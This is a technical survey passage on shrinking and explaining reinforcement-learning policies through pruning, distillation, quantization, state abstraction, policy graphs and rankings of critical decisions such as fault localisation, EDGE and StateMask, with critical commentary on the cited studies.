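Removing inputs does little to shrink a network. The driving policy in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) has 29 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units. Only 7,424 of its 73,986 parameters (about 10%) are weights on the inputs, so most of the savings have to come from the hidden layers. Khan and colleagues could cut 46% of the weights partly because they also adjusted the rest of the network to suit its smaller input.

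Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. The zeros still take up space in the weight matrices, so the network doesn't run much faster on ordinary hardware. Structured pruning removes whole units, which leaves smaller matrices and less arithmetic.

*PoPS* (Livne and Cohen, 2020) found that pruning methods developed for classification greatly reduced performance in deep reinforcement learning. Its alternative method prunes a policy in several rounds with further training, then converts the result into a smaller, fully connected network.

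Some policies can be pruned much more heavily than others. *The Impact of Quantization and Pruning on Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Lu, Alemi and Rawassizadeh, 2024) tested policies from five algorithms on five simulated robot tasks, removing between 5% and 70% of each network to find the heaviest pruning that kept at least 90% of the original return. About 40% of the policies fell below that threshold when more than 5% of the network was removed, and 80% did when more than 50% was removed. On a task where a humanoid stands up, however, three of the five policies stayed above it with 70% removed.

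Some of these policies were poor before pruning, so keeping 90% of their return means little. On Hopper, for instance, the PPO policy had a return of 21, while another algorithm's policy had 3,593. The practical gains were also small. Memory use fell by about 1%, and energy use tended to fall only when the pruned robot failed early and ended the episode.

Pruning during training lets the remaining weights adapt. *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) describes a method that switches units on and off at random and learns a probability of keeping each one. The probabilities settle at 0 or 1, which leaves a fixed, smaller network. The resulting agents had smaller networks than standard agents trained with the popular soft actor-critic algorithm, and outperformed them. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025)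 uses a simpler method that removes random connections before training and never restores them. Random pruning is less risky at that stage because the network does not yet depend on any connection.

### Choosing what to remove, and what to restore

The size of a weight is a crude guide to its importance. A filter in an image-processing network can have large weights but never respond to anything on the screen. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method, instead starts with the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution to the layer above. A filter that never responds gets a relevance of zero, even if its weights are large.

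*LRP-based Policy Pruning and Distillation of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Embedded Systems* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2022) used these scores to rank the filters of policies for Atari games, removed the least relevant ones, and then trained the pruned network to imitate the original. This reduced model size and running time. But the scores depend on the states used to compute them, so a filter that matters only in rare emergencies could get a low score.

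One remedy is to search for the failures that pruning causes and restore the weights needed to fix them. Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Safety Aware Neural Pruning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set 95% of a cart-pole policy's weights to zero. The pruned policy still met their target for average reward, but a search for violations of three safety limits found 37 failing episodes.

For each failure, the method works backwards from the end of the episode to the last state from which the original policy could still have recovered. It compares the actions of the original and pruned policies in these states and computes which weights most affect the difference. It then restores those weights from the original network, a few at a time, until all the failures it found are gone. For cart-pole, restoring 0.4% of the weights was enough, and the final network had 94.6% of its weights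 at zero. The other two tasks allowed much less pruning, 39% for a spacecraft landing and 42% for a two-legged walker.

The corrected network is safe only from the failures that the search found. The same researchers later added formal verification in a method called PRUVER. Gross and Spieker note that PRUVER focuses on reachability (whether a policy can reach certain states), while VERINTER can check more complex properties.

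### Distilling a large network into a small one

Distillation uses the original network, called the teacher, to train a smaller one, called the student. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) distinguishes two versions. In the online version, the student learns while the teacher is still improving. In the offline version, a finished teacher generates the training data.

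Irfan and colleagues show how much the training data matter. They reduced each hidden layer of their driving policy from 256 units to 64, which removed 91.6% of the parameters. The pruned policy failed on all five simulated courses, each tested over eight episodes: two for lane following, one with pedestrians, one with a stop sign and one with both pedestrians and a stop sign.

The researchers then trained two copies of it to imitate the original. One learned only from states in the hardest test, which had pedestrians and a stop sign. It completed every episode of the two stop-sign tests and none of the other three. The other copy learned from 62,176 states drawn from all five tests and passed every test. The training was otherwise identical, so a copy may fail at a simple task missing from its training data, even after mastering a harder one.

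Storing the successful student's weights as 8-bit integers made it about 1.5 times as fast but caused new failures at the stop sign. One version stopped correctly but often never drove on. Another, trained to allow for the lower precision, crossed the line without stopping in 11 of 16 episodes. This second version had higher fidelity, meaning its actions were more similar to the original's, but it drove more dangerously. The same 8-bit conversion did not harm the unpruned network. This was one small policy in one simulator, but the result is a good reason to run a compressed policy after every compression step instead of relying on fidelity.

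Distillation can work well even when the student is very small. *Quantization-aware Policy Distillation (QPD)* (2022) reports a policy network compressed to 0.5% of its original size with no loss of performance. *Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning in Hardware-Constrained Energy Management Systems* (2026) covers policies that control home batteries in 20 buildings. The best student had 78% fewer parameters than its teacher and ran with 38% less delay. The smallest had 96% fewer parameters and 63% less delay, and it achieved lower costs than its teacher, though in only 11 of the 20 buildings. A student can outperform its teacher because it doesn't copy every mistake.

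How much a smaller network helps depends on the rest of the system. The student driving policy takes about 19 microseconds to choose an action, and the system spends most of its computing time processing camera images. *SPAR* (2026) applies structured pruning to a much larger robot-control network that takes images and written instructions. On a small onboard computer, pruning cut the time per decision from 295 to 149 milliseconds and memory use from 7.1 to 2.6 gigabytes.

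### Effects on robustness

A robust policy keeps performing well when its observations are slightly wrong. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, consider an adversary that can shift each observation by up to ε. They prove a limit on how much expected return the adversary can take away:

$$\max_s \bigl[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\bigr] \le \alpha\, c\, \tilde L\, \varepsilon$$

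Here V is the value without an attack and Ṽ is the value under the worst attack. The constants α and c depend on the rewards, the discount and the type of policy. L̃ is a product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices, and it limits how fast the output can change with the input. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase L̃, so pruning cannot raise the limit.

The title overstates this result, because reducing the upper limit on the damage doesn't necessarily reduce the damage itself. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input x, and the output is 5 times the first minus 5 times the second. The output is always 0, so no attack on x can change it. Pruning the second unit's connection to the output lowers L̃ from 10 to about 7.1, but the output becomes 5x, which changes whenever x does. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can be loose, and that a tighter one may rise with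 pruning.

In the experiments, PPO policies for three simulated robots were pruned during training and tested under four kinds of attack. At the best pruning level for each robot, average performance under attack was typically 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the unpruned policy. Hopper's robustness improved with pruning up to about 40%, and HalfCheetah kept its normal performance up to about 70%. Walker2d's robustness collapsed beyond 50%, although an appendix gives 70% as its best level for magnitude pruning.

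The worst training run, however, scored below the unpruned baseline in seven of the 12 combinations of robot and pruning method. With magnitude pruning on Walker2d, it scored only 53% of the baseline. Some of this gap may be expected if the baseline is an average over several runs. Even so, an engineer who prunes a single policy can't assume it has become more robust without attacking that particular network to check.

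### Whether a smaller network is easier to understand

Pruning alone rarely makes a network readable. The 64-unit driving policy still has 6,210 parameters, and removing most of its units does not explain what the rest compute. Gross and Spieker treat connections as essential for safety if removing them causes a violation. An engineer can use this test to find connections to inspect, but it does not show what those connections do.

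Removing inputs helps a reader more because it rules out possible explanations for the policy's decisions. Once the passenger's x-location is removed from the taxi policy, no decision can depend on it, and every later analysis involves one fewer input. Smaller networks are also easier for verification software to handle, so pruning can make a proof possible even when the network is still too complex for a person to read.

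## Grouping states into a smaller model of behaviour

Pruning reduces the number of weights in a policy, but even a small network has to handle far more states than anyone could list. State abstraction reduces the number of states by treating many of them as one. An engineer can then draw a policy's behaviour as a graph, with perhaps a dozen groups of states and arrows for the moves between them. Unlike an attribution, the graph shows what tends to happen after an action. The groups also help testers avoid near-identical tests and help monitoring software spot unusual states.

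### Three rules for merging states

A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns every state s to a group φ(s). In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman describe several rules for grouping states. The loosest merges states that have the same best action. A stricter rule merges two states only if every action has the same Q-value in both. An even stricter rule merges them only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities.

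A cart-pole policy might push right both when the pole is almost upright and when it is tipping quickly to the right. The same-action rule merges these two states, but the Q-value rule separates them because pushing left is disastrous only when the pole is tipping quickly. The transition rule would separate even two states with identical Q-values if they led to different groups.

Grouping states by the policy's action reproduces its choices perfectly but doesn't explain them. For example, two groups, "push left" and "push right", can match any cart-pole policy in every state. Same-action groups also lose information needed for planning. Suppose the best action is "forward" both in a room with a prize and in an empty room. Merging the rooms makes them look equally valuable, so an agent choosing between their doors has no reason to pick the one with the prize. Walsh and colleagues state that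 an optimal policy for the merged model is also optimal for the original task under the Q-value and transition rules, but not always under the same-action rule.

Real tasks rarely contain states with exactly equal Q-values, so an engineer usually has to merge states that are only nearly equal. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove a limit on what this costs. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the optimal Q-values of any two merged states differ by at most ε for every action. Then for every state s,

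$$V^*(s) - V^{\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here V* is the value of the best possible policy, and V^φ is the value in the original task of the merged model's optimal policy. With γ = 0.99, no value can exceed 100. Merging states whose Q-values differ by up to 0.001 lowers the value by at most 20, but at a difference of 0.005 this limit reaches 100, so it excludes no possible loss.

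Abel and colleagues' limit for similar transitions is much weaker, because it also grows with the number of states. For a task with 100 states and the same γ, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.0000005. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) improves on this limit, but gives an example in which merging two similar states leads the agent to choose the wrong action in one of them.

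All these limits apply to a policy computed from the merged model. They do not guarantee that a graph of an already trained network is accurate, and the network's own Q-values only estimate the optimal ones.

### Building an Abstract Policy Graph

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) describes a method for drawing such a graph. The method needs a deterministic policy, an estimate of its value function and a set of recorded steps, each with a state, an action and the next state. It also needs yes-or-no features, so an engineer has to convert cart-pole's four numbers into questions such as "is the pole leaning right?" The policy still receives the original numbers.

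Suppose a simple cart-pole policy always pushes the cart in the direction the pole is rotating. The method discards any recorded step in which the policy would now act differently, then sorts the rest by action. This gives two groups, "push right" and "push left". Next, it measures how much each feature f matters within each group c:

$$I_f(c) = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states in which the answer is no and yes, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states. In the "push right" group, say the average value is 90 when the pole leans left, because it is already swinging back, and 80 when it leans right, because it is tipping further. If the pole leans left in half the states and right in the other half, the importance of the lean is (90 − 80) × 0.5 = 5.

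The method finds the feature with the largest absolute importance in any group, splits that group by that feature and recalculates the importances. It stops when every importance is below a threshold. With a threshold of 3 and the other features scoring below 3, both groups split once by the direction of lean, making four groups.

Finally, the method estimates the probability of moving from one group to another as the share of recorded steps from the first group that end in the second. With made-up figures, the finished graph might look like this:

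| Group | Pole | Action | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leaning right, tipping further right | Push right | B 90%, A 10% |
| B | Leaning right, swinging back left | Push left | A 80%, B 10%, D 10% |
| C | Leaning left, tipping further left | Push left | D 90%, C 10% |
| D | Leaning left, swinging back right | Push right | C 80%, D 10%, B 10% |

To find out why the policy pushed right, an engineer looks up the group that contains the state at that moment. If it is group A, the pole was leaning right and tipping further. In 90% of recorded cases, the pole was swinging back by the next step, and the policy then pushes left to slow it down. The explanation omits the cart's position because it made little difference to the value within the group.

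The threshold needs to be chosen carefully. Topin and Veloso treat the importance as the expected change in value when a feature flips, but the square root is never more than 0.5, so the actual difference between the two averages is at least twice the importance. For rare features, the ratio is much higher. If the pole leaned right in only 1% of the "push right" states, the same 10-point difference would have an importance of about 1, and the method would not split the group. A large group that looks safe can therefore include rare but dangerous states.

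The running time is at worst proportional to |F|² × |tr_samples|, where |F| is the number of features and |tr_samples| is the number of recorded steps. Scoring a group requires checking every feature of every step in it, and each step goes through at most |F| splits because each split settles one feature.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on PrereqWorld, a simulated production task in which making some items uses up others. Each feature records whether the agent has a particular item. In an example with eight items, one group contained every state in which the agent had items 2 and 3, and the policy always made item 1 in those states. Item 1 requires exactly those two items, so an engineer could check this part of the policy against the recipe.

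In a version with 15 items and 32,768 states, the researchers used the graph to label each feature of a state as important or unimportant to the policy, then compared the labels with the true answers. Over 93% of the labels were correct when the method was given only 10% of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% were correct when it was given 80%. The graphs also stayed small, with the number of groups growing more slowly than the number of items as the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion.

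PrereqWorld suits the method unusually well, though. Its features are already yes-or-no, and the researchers computed the policies and values with a planning algorithm instead of training a neural network. With a deep policy, errors in the value estimates could cause wrong splits.

### Making the groups readable

*CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) adds descriptions in words to the graph so that users can tell what its groups mean. The method clusters at most 500 recorded steps by state, action and value, using a decision tree that the user can cut at different heights for a larger or smaller graph. The user also supplies simple statements, such as "the cart is moving right", with a test for each. The method labels a group with the statements that are true for more than a set share of its states, so a label can be false for some states in the group.

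McCalmon and colleagues tested their graphs on people recruited online, using Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Participants saw a picture of the car and had to pick the matching group and the policy's next action. With a CAPS graph, 70% got both right, compared with 3% for an Abstract Policy Graph and 16% for an older kind of graph. Only the CAPS graph had written labels, although Topin and Veloso's method can also list the feature values that define each group. The study is therefore better evidence for labels than for a particular way of grouping states. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) adds counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the policy to act differently.

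In *ASAP*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023) instead group states by the inputs the policy relies on in each one. They train a second network to sort states into groups and give each group a weight between 0 and 1 for each input. A low weight moves that input towards its value at the start of an episode. Training adjusts the groups and weights to keep the weights as low as possible while leaving the policy's action probabilities almost unchanged.

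To test the groups, they assigned one action to each and used the groups to control the task. In cart-pole, five groups were enough for a perfect score of 500. Five groups based on state value lasted only 9.26 steps on average, probably because a pole tipping left and a pole tipping right can have the same value but require opposite pushes. Topin and Veloso avoid this problem by sorting states by action before they compare values. In Flappy Bird, where timing is critical, ASAP's groups scored 458 against 480 for the original policy, and none of the six alternatives scored more than 2.1. In Mountain Car and Acrobot, grouping by the policy's internal activity worked slightly better. The five-group cart-pole controller is less simple than it sounds because it still needs a neural network to decide which group a state belongs to.

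In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) build graphs by watching an agent, without access to its network or reward function. They point out that earlier graphs explain actions only by their immediate results. In their approach, the user proposes a goal, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and the method calculates from the graph how strongly the agent's behaviour at each moment points towards that goal. The method can then explain an action by whether it helps or hinders the goal. They also measure the reliability and interpretability of the explanations, which tend to conflict. A user who finds many states with no apparent goal can propose another goal or describe the states differently.

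### Training a policy to be easier to group

All these methods leave the policy unchanged. *ATA* (2025) presents *Abstract-Train-Abstract*, which changes the training so that the policy is easier to summarise. It is based on the observation that graphs with larger clusters tend to have higher fidelity. The method divides the state space into abstract states, trains the policy on these, and then clusters them so that each cluster has only one action.

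Zhang's *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* describes the underlying idea of turning an infinite range of states into a finite set before training begins. In cart-pole, for example, the policy might receive "pole between 2 and 3 degrees" instead of an exact angle. It must then choose the same action for every angle in that range, so it cannot switch back and forth between nearby angles. Neighbouring ranges with the same action can be merged into one large cluster, and the policy takes that action in every state in the cluster.

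*ATA* reports up to 26.63% higher fidelity than the best earlier methods, with competitive rewards. In its user study, people's predictions of the policy's actions were 35.7% more accurate on average. Part of the improvement comes from explaining a simpler policy, so the method does not help an engineer who has to explain a network already in use.

Coarse states can also reduce performance. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) trained controllers with fine, intermediate and coarse divisions of the state space. A coarse division worked about as well as a fine one for swinging up a pendulum, but finer divisions gave better results in cart-pole and Mountain Car.

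### Turning a policy with memory into a finite-state machine

Some policies have a memory because the current observation does not contain everything they need. A recurrent network stores this memory as a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Grouping observations alone would miss part of the reason for the network's actions, since the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before.

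Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert such a network into a Moore machine. This has a finite set of memory states, each with a fixed action, and a table that gives the next memory state for each combination of current memory state and observation. The conversion takes several steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its memory and its internal summary of each observation.
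2. Train two small networks, one for memory and one for observations, to compress these records into codes made only of −1, 0 and 1, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that all information passes through the codes. If performance drops, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run it again, list every code that appears and record which memory code follows which.
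5. Merge states and observations that are interchangeable, using a standard algorithm.

On small tasks where the researchers knew the correct machine, the method recovered it in nearly every case. They then applied it to six Atari games. A Pong policy shrank from 373 memory states and 372 observations to 3 states and 10 observations, and kept its perfect score of 21. In this machine the observation alone determines the next state, so the policy doesn't use its memory.

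The machines for Bowling and Freeway had only one observation, so these policies ignore the screen. The Freeway policy always moves up, and the Bowling policy plays a fixed sequence of actions and then repeats a loop. This works partly because the researchers used deterministic versions of the games. The Bowling result is particularly useful because the pattern isn't obvious from watching the policy play.

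However, the score fell from 773 to at most 423 in Breakout, and from 1,820 to at most 1,430 in Space Invaders. The codes represented rare situations poorly. For example, a player who clears the first wall in Breakout has to press the fire button to continue, but the converted policy never did and ran out of time. Koul and colleagues also did not work out what the remaining observations mean. This would be hard for Boxing, where the smallest machine has 13 states and 79 observations.

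Memory graphs can also expose mistakes. *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents* (2023) ran trained policies for 10,000 episodes on small problems with hidden information and graphed the combinations of observation and memory state that the policies passed through. One graph showed that the trained policy was not optimal.

### When the graph predicts an impossible future

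An Abstract Policy Graph treats every state in a group as having the same chances of moving to each of the other groups. In the cart-pole graph, a pole in group B has a 10% chance of crossing the vertical and entering group D on the next step. But a pole leaning 8 degrees to the right and swinging back at 11.5 degrees per second moves only 0.23 degrees in a 0.02-second step, so it cannot cross. A pole leaning 0.1 degrees at the same speed is certain to cross. The 10% therefore reflects only the mixture of states in the group.

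The next group depends on the previous group as well as the current one, so the graph has lost the Markov property. A pole that enters B from D has just crossed the vertical and must be very close to it, so it is much more likely to cross back than a pole that has come from A. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which merging just two states makes both the transitions and the rewards depend on history, so no MDP built on the groups can be faithful to the original.

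The percentages also depend on how often the agent visits each state in a group. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this can change with the policy and over the course of an episode. This is a problem for graphs built from old training data. Topin and Veloso's method removes steps in which the current policy would act differently, but the remaining steps may still come mostly from states that only earlier versions of the policy visited often.

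Topin and Veloso acknowledge that they assume the Markov property, and they measured the resulting error by predicting actions several steps ahead in PrereqWorld. The predictions were consistently correct when the task was deterministic. When outcomes were random, accuracy fell gradually as they predicted further ahead. These results are encouraging for PrereqWorld, but an average over many episodes can still hide impossible predictions for particular states.

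A missing transition in the graph can also mislead. *StructRL* (2026), which uses graphs of past experience to train agents, distinguishes two problems. A graph may lack a transition because the agent has never tried it, or it may merge states that have different successors, as happened in a maze task called PointMaze. Collecting more data can fill in missing transitions, but it does not separate states that the grouping rule has merged.

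Splitting group B at 1 degree would stop the graph from predicting that a pole at 8 degrees might cross on the next step. But poles at 0.1 and 0.9 degrees would still share a group despite having different futures, and repeated splitting eventually produces a graph too large to read. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead derives conditions under which an abstraction keeps the Markov property, and trains a network to meet them. The training includes identifying which action connects two consecutive states and telling real pairs of consecutive states from false ones. But the resulting abstract states are lists of numbers, so a person would still have to work out what they mean.

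## Finding the decisions that matter and simplifying the rest

A policy graph covers every group of states, including those where almost any action works, such as when the pole in cart-pole is nearly upright. Several methods rank decisions by how much they affect the outcome. An engineer can then study the important decisions and replace the rest with a simple rule, such as repeating the previous action.

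### Counting passes and failures

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Sun and colleagues, 2020) adapts a debugging technique called spectrum-based fault localisation. With this technique, a programmer runs a program on many test inputs and records which lines of code ran in each test and whether the test passed. Lines that run mostly in failing tests are most likely to contain the bug.

To rank a policy's decisions instead of lines of code, an engineer needs the policy, a simulator, a default action and a pass condition, such as keeping the pole up for all 200 steps. The method then works as follows:

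1. Start a run. When the agent reaches a state for the first time, decide at random whether to replace the policy's action there with the default. Stick to that choice if the state comes up again in the same run.
2. Mark the run as a pass or a fail.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. For each state, count the runs that visited it and kept the policy's action (e) or took the default (n), separating passes (p) from fails (f). This gives four counts: a_ep, a_ef, a_np and a_nf.
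4. Turn the counts into a score and sort the states by it.

Pouget and colleagues use four scoring formulas from debugging. One of them, Ochiai, is

$$\frac{a_{ef}}{\sqrt{(a_{ef}+a_{nf})(a_{ef}+a_{ep})}}$$

In debugging, a high score marks a line that tends to run when tests fail. With the counts defined above, it would mark a state in which following the policy tends to go with failure. To find the decisions that success depends on, passes and fails have to trade places:

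$$\frac{a_{ep}}{\sqrt{(a_{ep}+a_{np})(a_{ep}+a_{ef})}}$$

The paper does not mention this swap, but its results make sense only with something like it. Three of the same researchers had already used these formulas to rank the pixels of an image in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019), where they admit to "slightly abusing" the notions of passing and failing tests.

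Suppose 200 cart-pole runs visit two states, and half of the runs pass:

| State | Policy's action: pass / fail | Default action: pass / fail | Ochiai as printed | Ochiai with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole tipping quickly | 90 / 30 | 10 / 70 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Pole upright | 60 / 60 | 40 / 40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The swapped formula correctly ranks the tipping pole first, while the printed formula ranks the upright pole first. The upright pole scores 0.55 even though the choice of action there makes no difference, so the scores are useful only for comparing states.

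Even the comparison can mislead. Suppose a third state comes up only in runs that are already going well, and all 100 of those runs pass, 60 with the policy's action and 40 with the default. The decision in this state doesn't matter either, but its swapped score is 0.77, almost as high as the score for the tipping pole.

### How much of a policy can go

To test a ranking, Pouget and colleagues built pruned policies, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and take a default action everywhere else, without any retraining. They measured in how many states a pruned policy had to follow the original to recover 90% of the original return. For Atari games, they measured return relative to random play. The default action was to repeat the previous action.

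| Task | States that keep the policy's action | Same, with states ranked at random | Steps that use the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% |
| Cart-pole | 31% | 65% | 22% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% |
| Riverraid | 95% | 100% | 99% |

MiniGrid is a small maze in which the agent must find the gap in a wall. Breakout was the only task in which the default could replace the policy in 90% of the ranked states. In six of the 23 Atari games, no pruned policy recovered 90% of the return.

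The last column better shows how much simpler the behaviour becomes, because the states that keep the policy's action may be the most common ones. In StarGunner, the default replaced the policy in 60% of states but only about 1% of steps. In 13 of the 17 Atari games that reached the target, the pruned policy still needed the original for more than 80% of its steps. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers took the best of the four formulas at each point.

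Ranking states by how often they occur does well when measured by the share of states restored, because restoring the original policy in a few common states means it is used most of the time. The ranking does much worse when measured by the share of steps that use the original policy. In cart-pole, the pole is most often centred, but the fault-localisation scores are highest when it is close to falling.

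Pouget and colleagues also compared a good cart-pole policy, which had an average return of 200, with one they had stopped training early, which had an average return of 97. The two policies chose the same action in about 64% of states overall, but in about 80% of the top-ranked tenth. This is only one pair of policies on an easy task, but it suggests that policies learn the most important decisions first, and that the weaker policy loses most of its return in lower-ranked states.

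### Three choices that shape the ranking

A decision's importance is relative to the default action. In MiniGrid, repeating the previous action usually means walking straight ahead, so the ranking highlights the places where the agent has to turn. When the default was random actions instead, the cart-pole policy had to control 61% of the steps rather than 22%, and the Pong policy 96% rather than 42%. The random default worked better in a few games, such as Phoenix, where the policy had to control 71% of the steps rather than 97%.

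The pass condition determines what the decisions are important for. If a run of a driving policy passes when there is no crash, the ranking shows which decisions prevent crashes but reveals little about which ones save time. Pouget and colleagues wanted the decisions that matter for return, so they set a minimum score for each task. They chose the minimum to balance passes and fails, as these formulas require. Because runs full of default actions tend to go badly, the minimum often had to be low. A run of RoadRunner passed with 600 points, although the original policy averages about 30,000. Decisions that matter only after the agent reaches 600 points therefore look unimportant.

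The state abstraction decides which states share a set of counts. For cart-pole, it rounds the four inputs and drops their signs, so a pole leaning left is treated like one leaning right. This works when the default is to repeat the previous action. It would fail if the default were to push right, because that push keeps the pole up when it leans one way but topples it when it leans the other.

For Atari games, the state abstraction shrank the screen to 18 × 14 grey pixels with only a few levels of brightness. This was still too detailed for Boxing. About 75% of the states the pruned policies reached had never come up during the ranking, so the agent took the default action in them and recovered only 30% of the return. An abstraction made for Breakout, which used only the rough positions of the ball and paddle, cut the share of steps that needed the policy from 54% to 41%. But the share of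 states that had to keep the policy's action rose from 10% to 40%, partly because each abstract state covered many more screens.

### Measuring the effect of a decision, alone or in a group

Fault localisation counts what tends to occur together. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, instead estimate how much a decision changes the return:

$$C(s,a) = V_{\pi,a}(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \text{random}}\bigl[V_{\pi,a'}(s_0)\bigr]$$

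Here V_{π,a}(s₀) is the expected return from the start of an episode if the agent takes action a at this one decision and follows the policy otherwise. The second term is the average return if it takes a random action there instead. Huang and colleagues' measure of a critical state makes a similar comparison but uses the network's Q-values, whereas this method only requires running the policy. An engineer with a complete model of the task could calculate the effect exactly.

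This approach avoids the problem with the third cart-pole state. Every run that visits that state passes, whichever action the agent takes there, so the estimated effect is zero. When the pole is tipping, the policy's action raises the pass rate from 12.5% to 75%.

McNamee and Chockler tested their ranking with pruned policies in 20 MiniGrid mazes containing lava. It did about as well as fault localisation. They still prefer their ranking because its score has a clear meaning, which is a fair argument if someone has to act on the size of an effect, not just its rank.

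Neither method handles decisions that matter only in combination. For example, a robot might have two chances to turn off a corridor. Replacing either turn does no harm, but replacing both makes it miss the exit. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2023) therefore ranks groups of states. The method collects successful runs in which most states took the default, and failed runs in which only a few did. It then uses principal component analysis to find groups of states that tend to matter together, and ranks each group by the return of a policy that takes the default everywhere else.

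In the Atari games Bowling and Krull, the groups recovered most of the return with a clearly smaller share of states than fault localisation needed. In Krull, one version of the method also beat every alternative when compared by share of steps. But the method worked best in these two games. In many others, it beat fault localisation or visit frequency but not both. Levin and Chockler recommend trying several rankings on each policy.

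### Predicting the final reward with EDGE

*EDGE*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, takes recorded episodes as input, each with its states, actions and final reward, such as a win or a loss. It does not need access to the policy network or its value estimates.

A recurrent network summarises the episode up to each time step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then turns each summary into a single number. The Gaussian process models similarities between whole episodes as well as between steps. The predicted reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights show how important each step is.

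To test an explanation, Guo and colleagues take the longest unbroken stretch among its top-ranked steps. They replay the episode up to that point, make the agent act at random during the stretch, and then let the policy finish the game. The score is

$$\log(p_l) - \log(p_d)$$

where p_l is the stretch's share of the episode and p_d is the change in reward as a share of the largest possible change. If random actions in 5% of an episode change the reward by half the maximum, the score is log 0.05 − log 0.5 ≈ −2.3. Lower is better, because it means that a short stretch had a large effect. Guo and colleagues call this the fidelity of the explanation.

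EDGE had the best scores in all three main test games. When the Pong agent acted at random at the 30 time steps that EDGE had most often identified as important in 2,000 winning episodes, its win rate in new games fell by 65 percentage points. It fell by 20 to 30 points when four other methods chose the steps.

The standard version of EDGE uses the same weights for every episode, so it gives step 40, for example, the same importance in each one. This can work in Pong, where the same agent's games unfold in similar ways, but it works poorly for tasks with varied episodes. The Gaussian process helps somewhat, because it can pick out other steps closely related to the important ones in a particular game.

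In *AIRS*, Yu, Guo and colleagues replace the fixed weights with a network that computes new weights for each episode. They used this method on policies for security tasks and found two bugs in the reward function of CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks on computer networks. Microsoft acknowledged the findings.

### Learning which decisions to randomise

StateMask, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) present in *StateMask*, trains a second network to decide at each step whether the agent follows its policy or takes a random action. It needs the agent's observations, the policy's answers to them and a simulator. Training solves

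$$\min_\theta \bigl|\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi)\bigr|$$

where η is the expected return, π is the original policy and π_θ is the same policy with some of its actions randomised. A further condition requires the mask to randomise at least a set share of actions, since a mask that never did so would match the original return perfectly. The probability that the mask leaves the policy's action alone is the importance of that state.

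The mask is trained to match the original return, not to maximise it. Random actions can improve a bad policy, so a mask trained to maximise return might hide the decisions that explain why the policy does badly. When Cheng and colleagues tried maximising return on poorly trained policies, the explanations had lower fidelity.

The StateMask paper reports two tests on ten games. In the first, randomising the less important actions changed the return by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most. In the second, a version of EDGE's replay test in which higher scores are better, StateMask scored highest in every game. If the return holds up when actions at the unimportant steps are random, the mask has missed little that matters. The replay test checks that the steps ranked as important do affect the return, which should fall when the actions there are random. Pouget and colleagues' pruned policies provide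 only the first kind of evidence.

StateMask's lead over EDGE varied between games. Randomising the 10% of steps that StateMask ranked highest cut the Pong agent's win rate by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 for EDGE. In the board game Connect 4, the drops were 35 and 33 points, a difference within the variation between runs. In a survey that asked 41 people which explanation of a near-optimal agent best matched their intuition, 71% chose StateMask's over those of three other methods, though an explanation can match people's intuition without being accurate.

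StateMask can also miss important decisions whose effects cancel out. If a random action at one step loses 10 points and a random action at another gains 10, the mask can randomise both without changing the return. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

Later methods build on the same idea. *RICE* (2024) simplifies the mask's training by using ordinary PPO with a bonus for each randomised action, then restarts the agent's training from the critical states the mask finds. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends masking to several agents that share information, in tasks such as simulated football and motorway driving.

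### A shorter list of decisions, but the same network

These methods reduce the number of decisions an engineer has to examine, but none of them makes the network smaller. The pruned cart-pole policy uses its network in only 22% of steps, but the network keeps all its weights, and the software also has to store the ranking and look up each state in it. StateMask adds a second network, which is no easier to read than the original.

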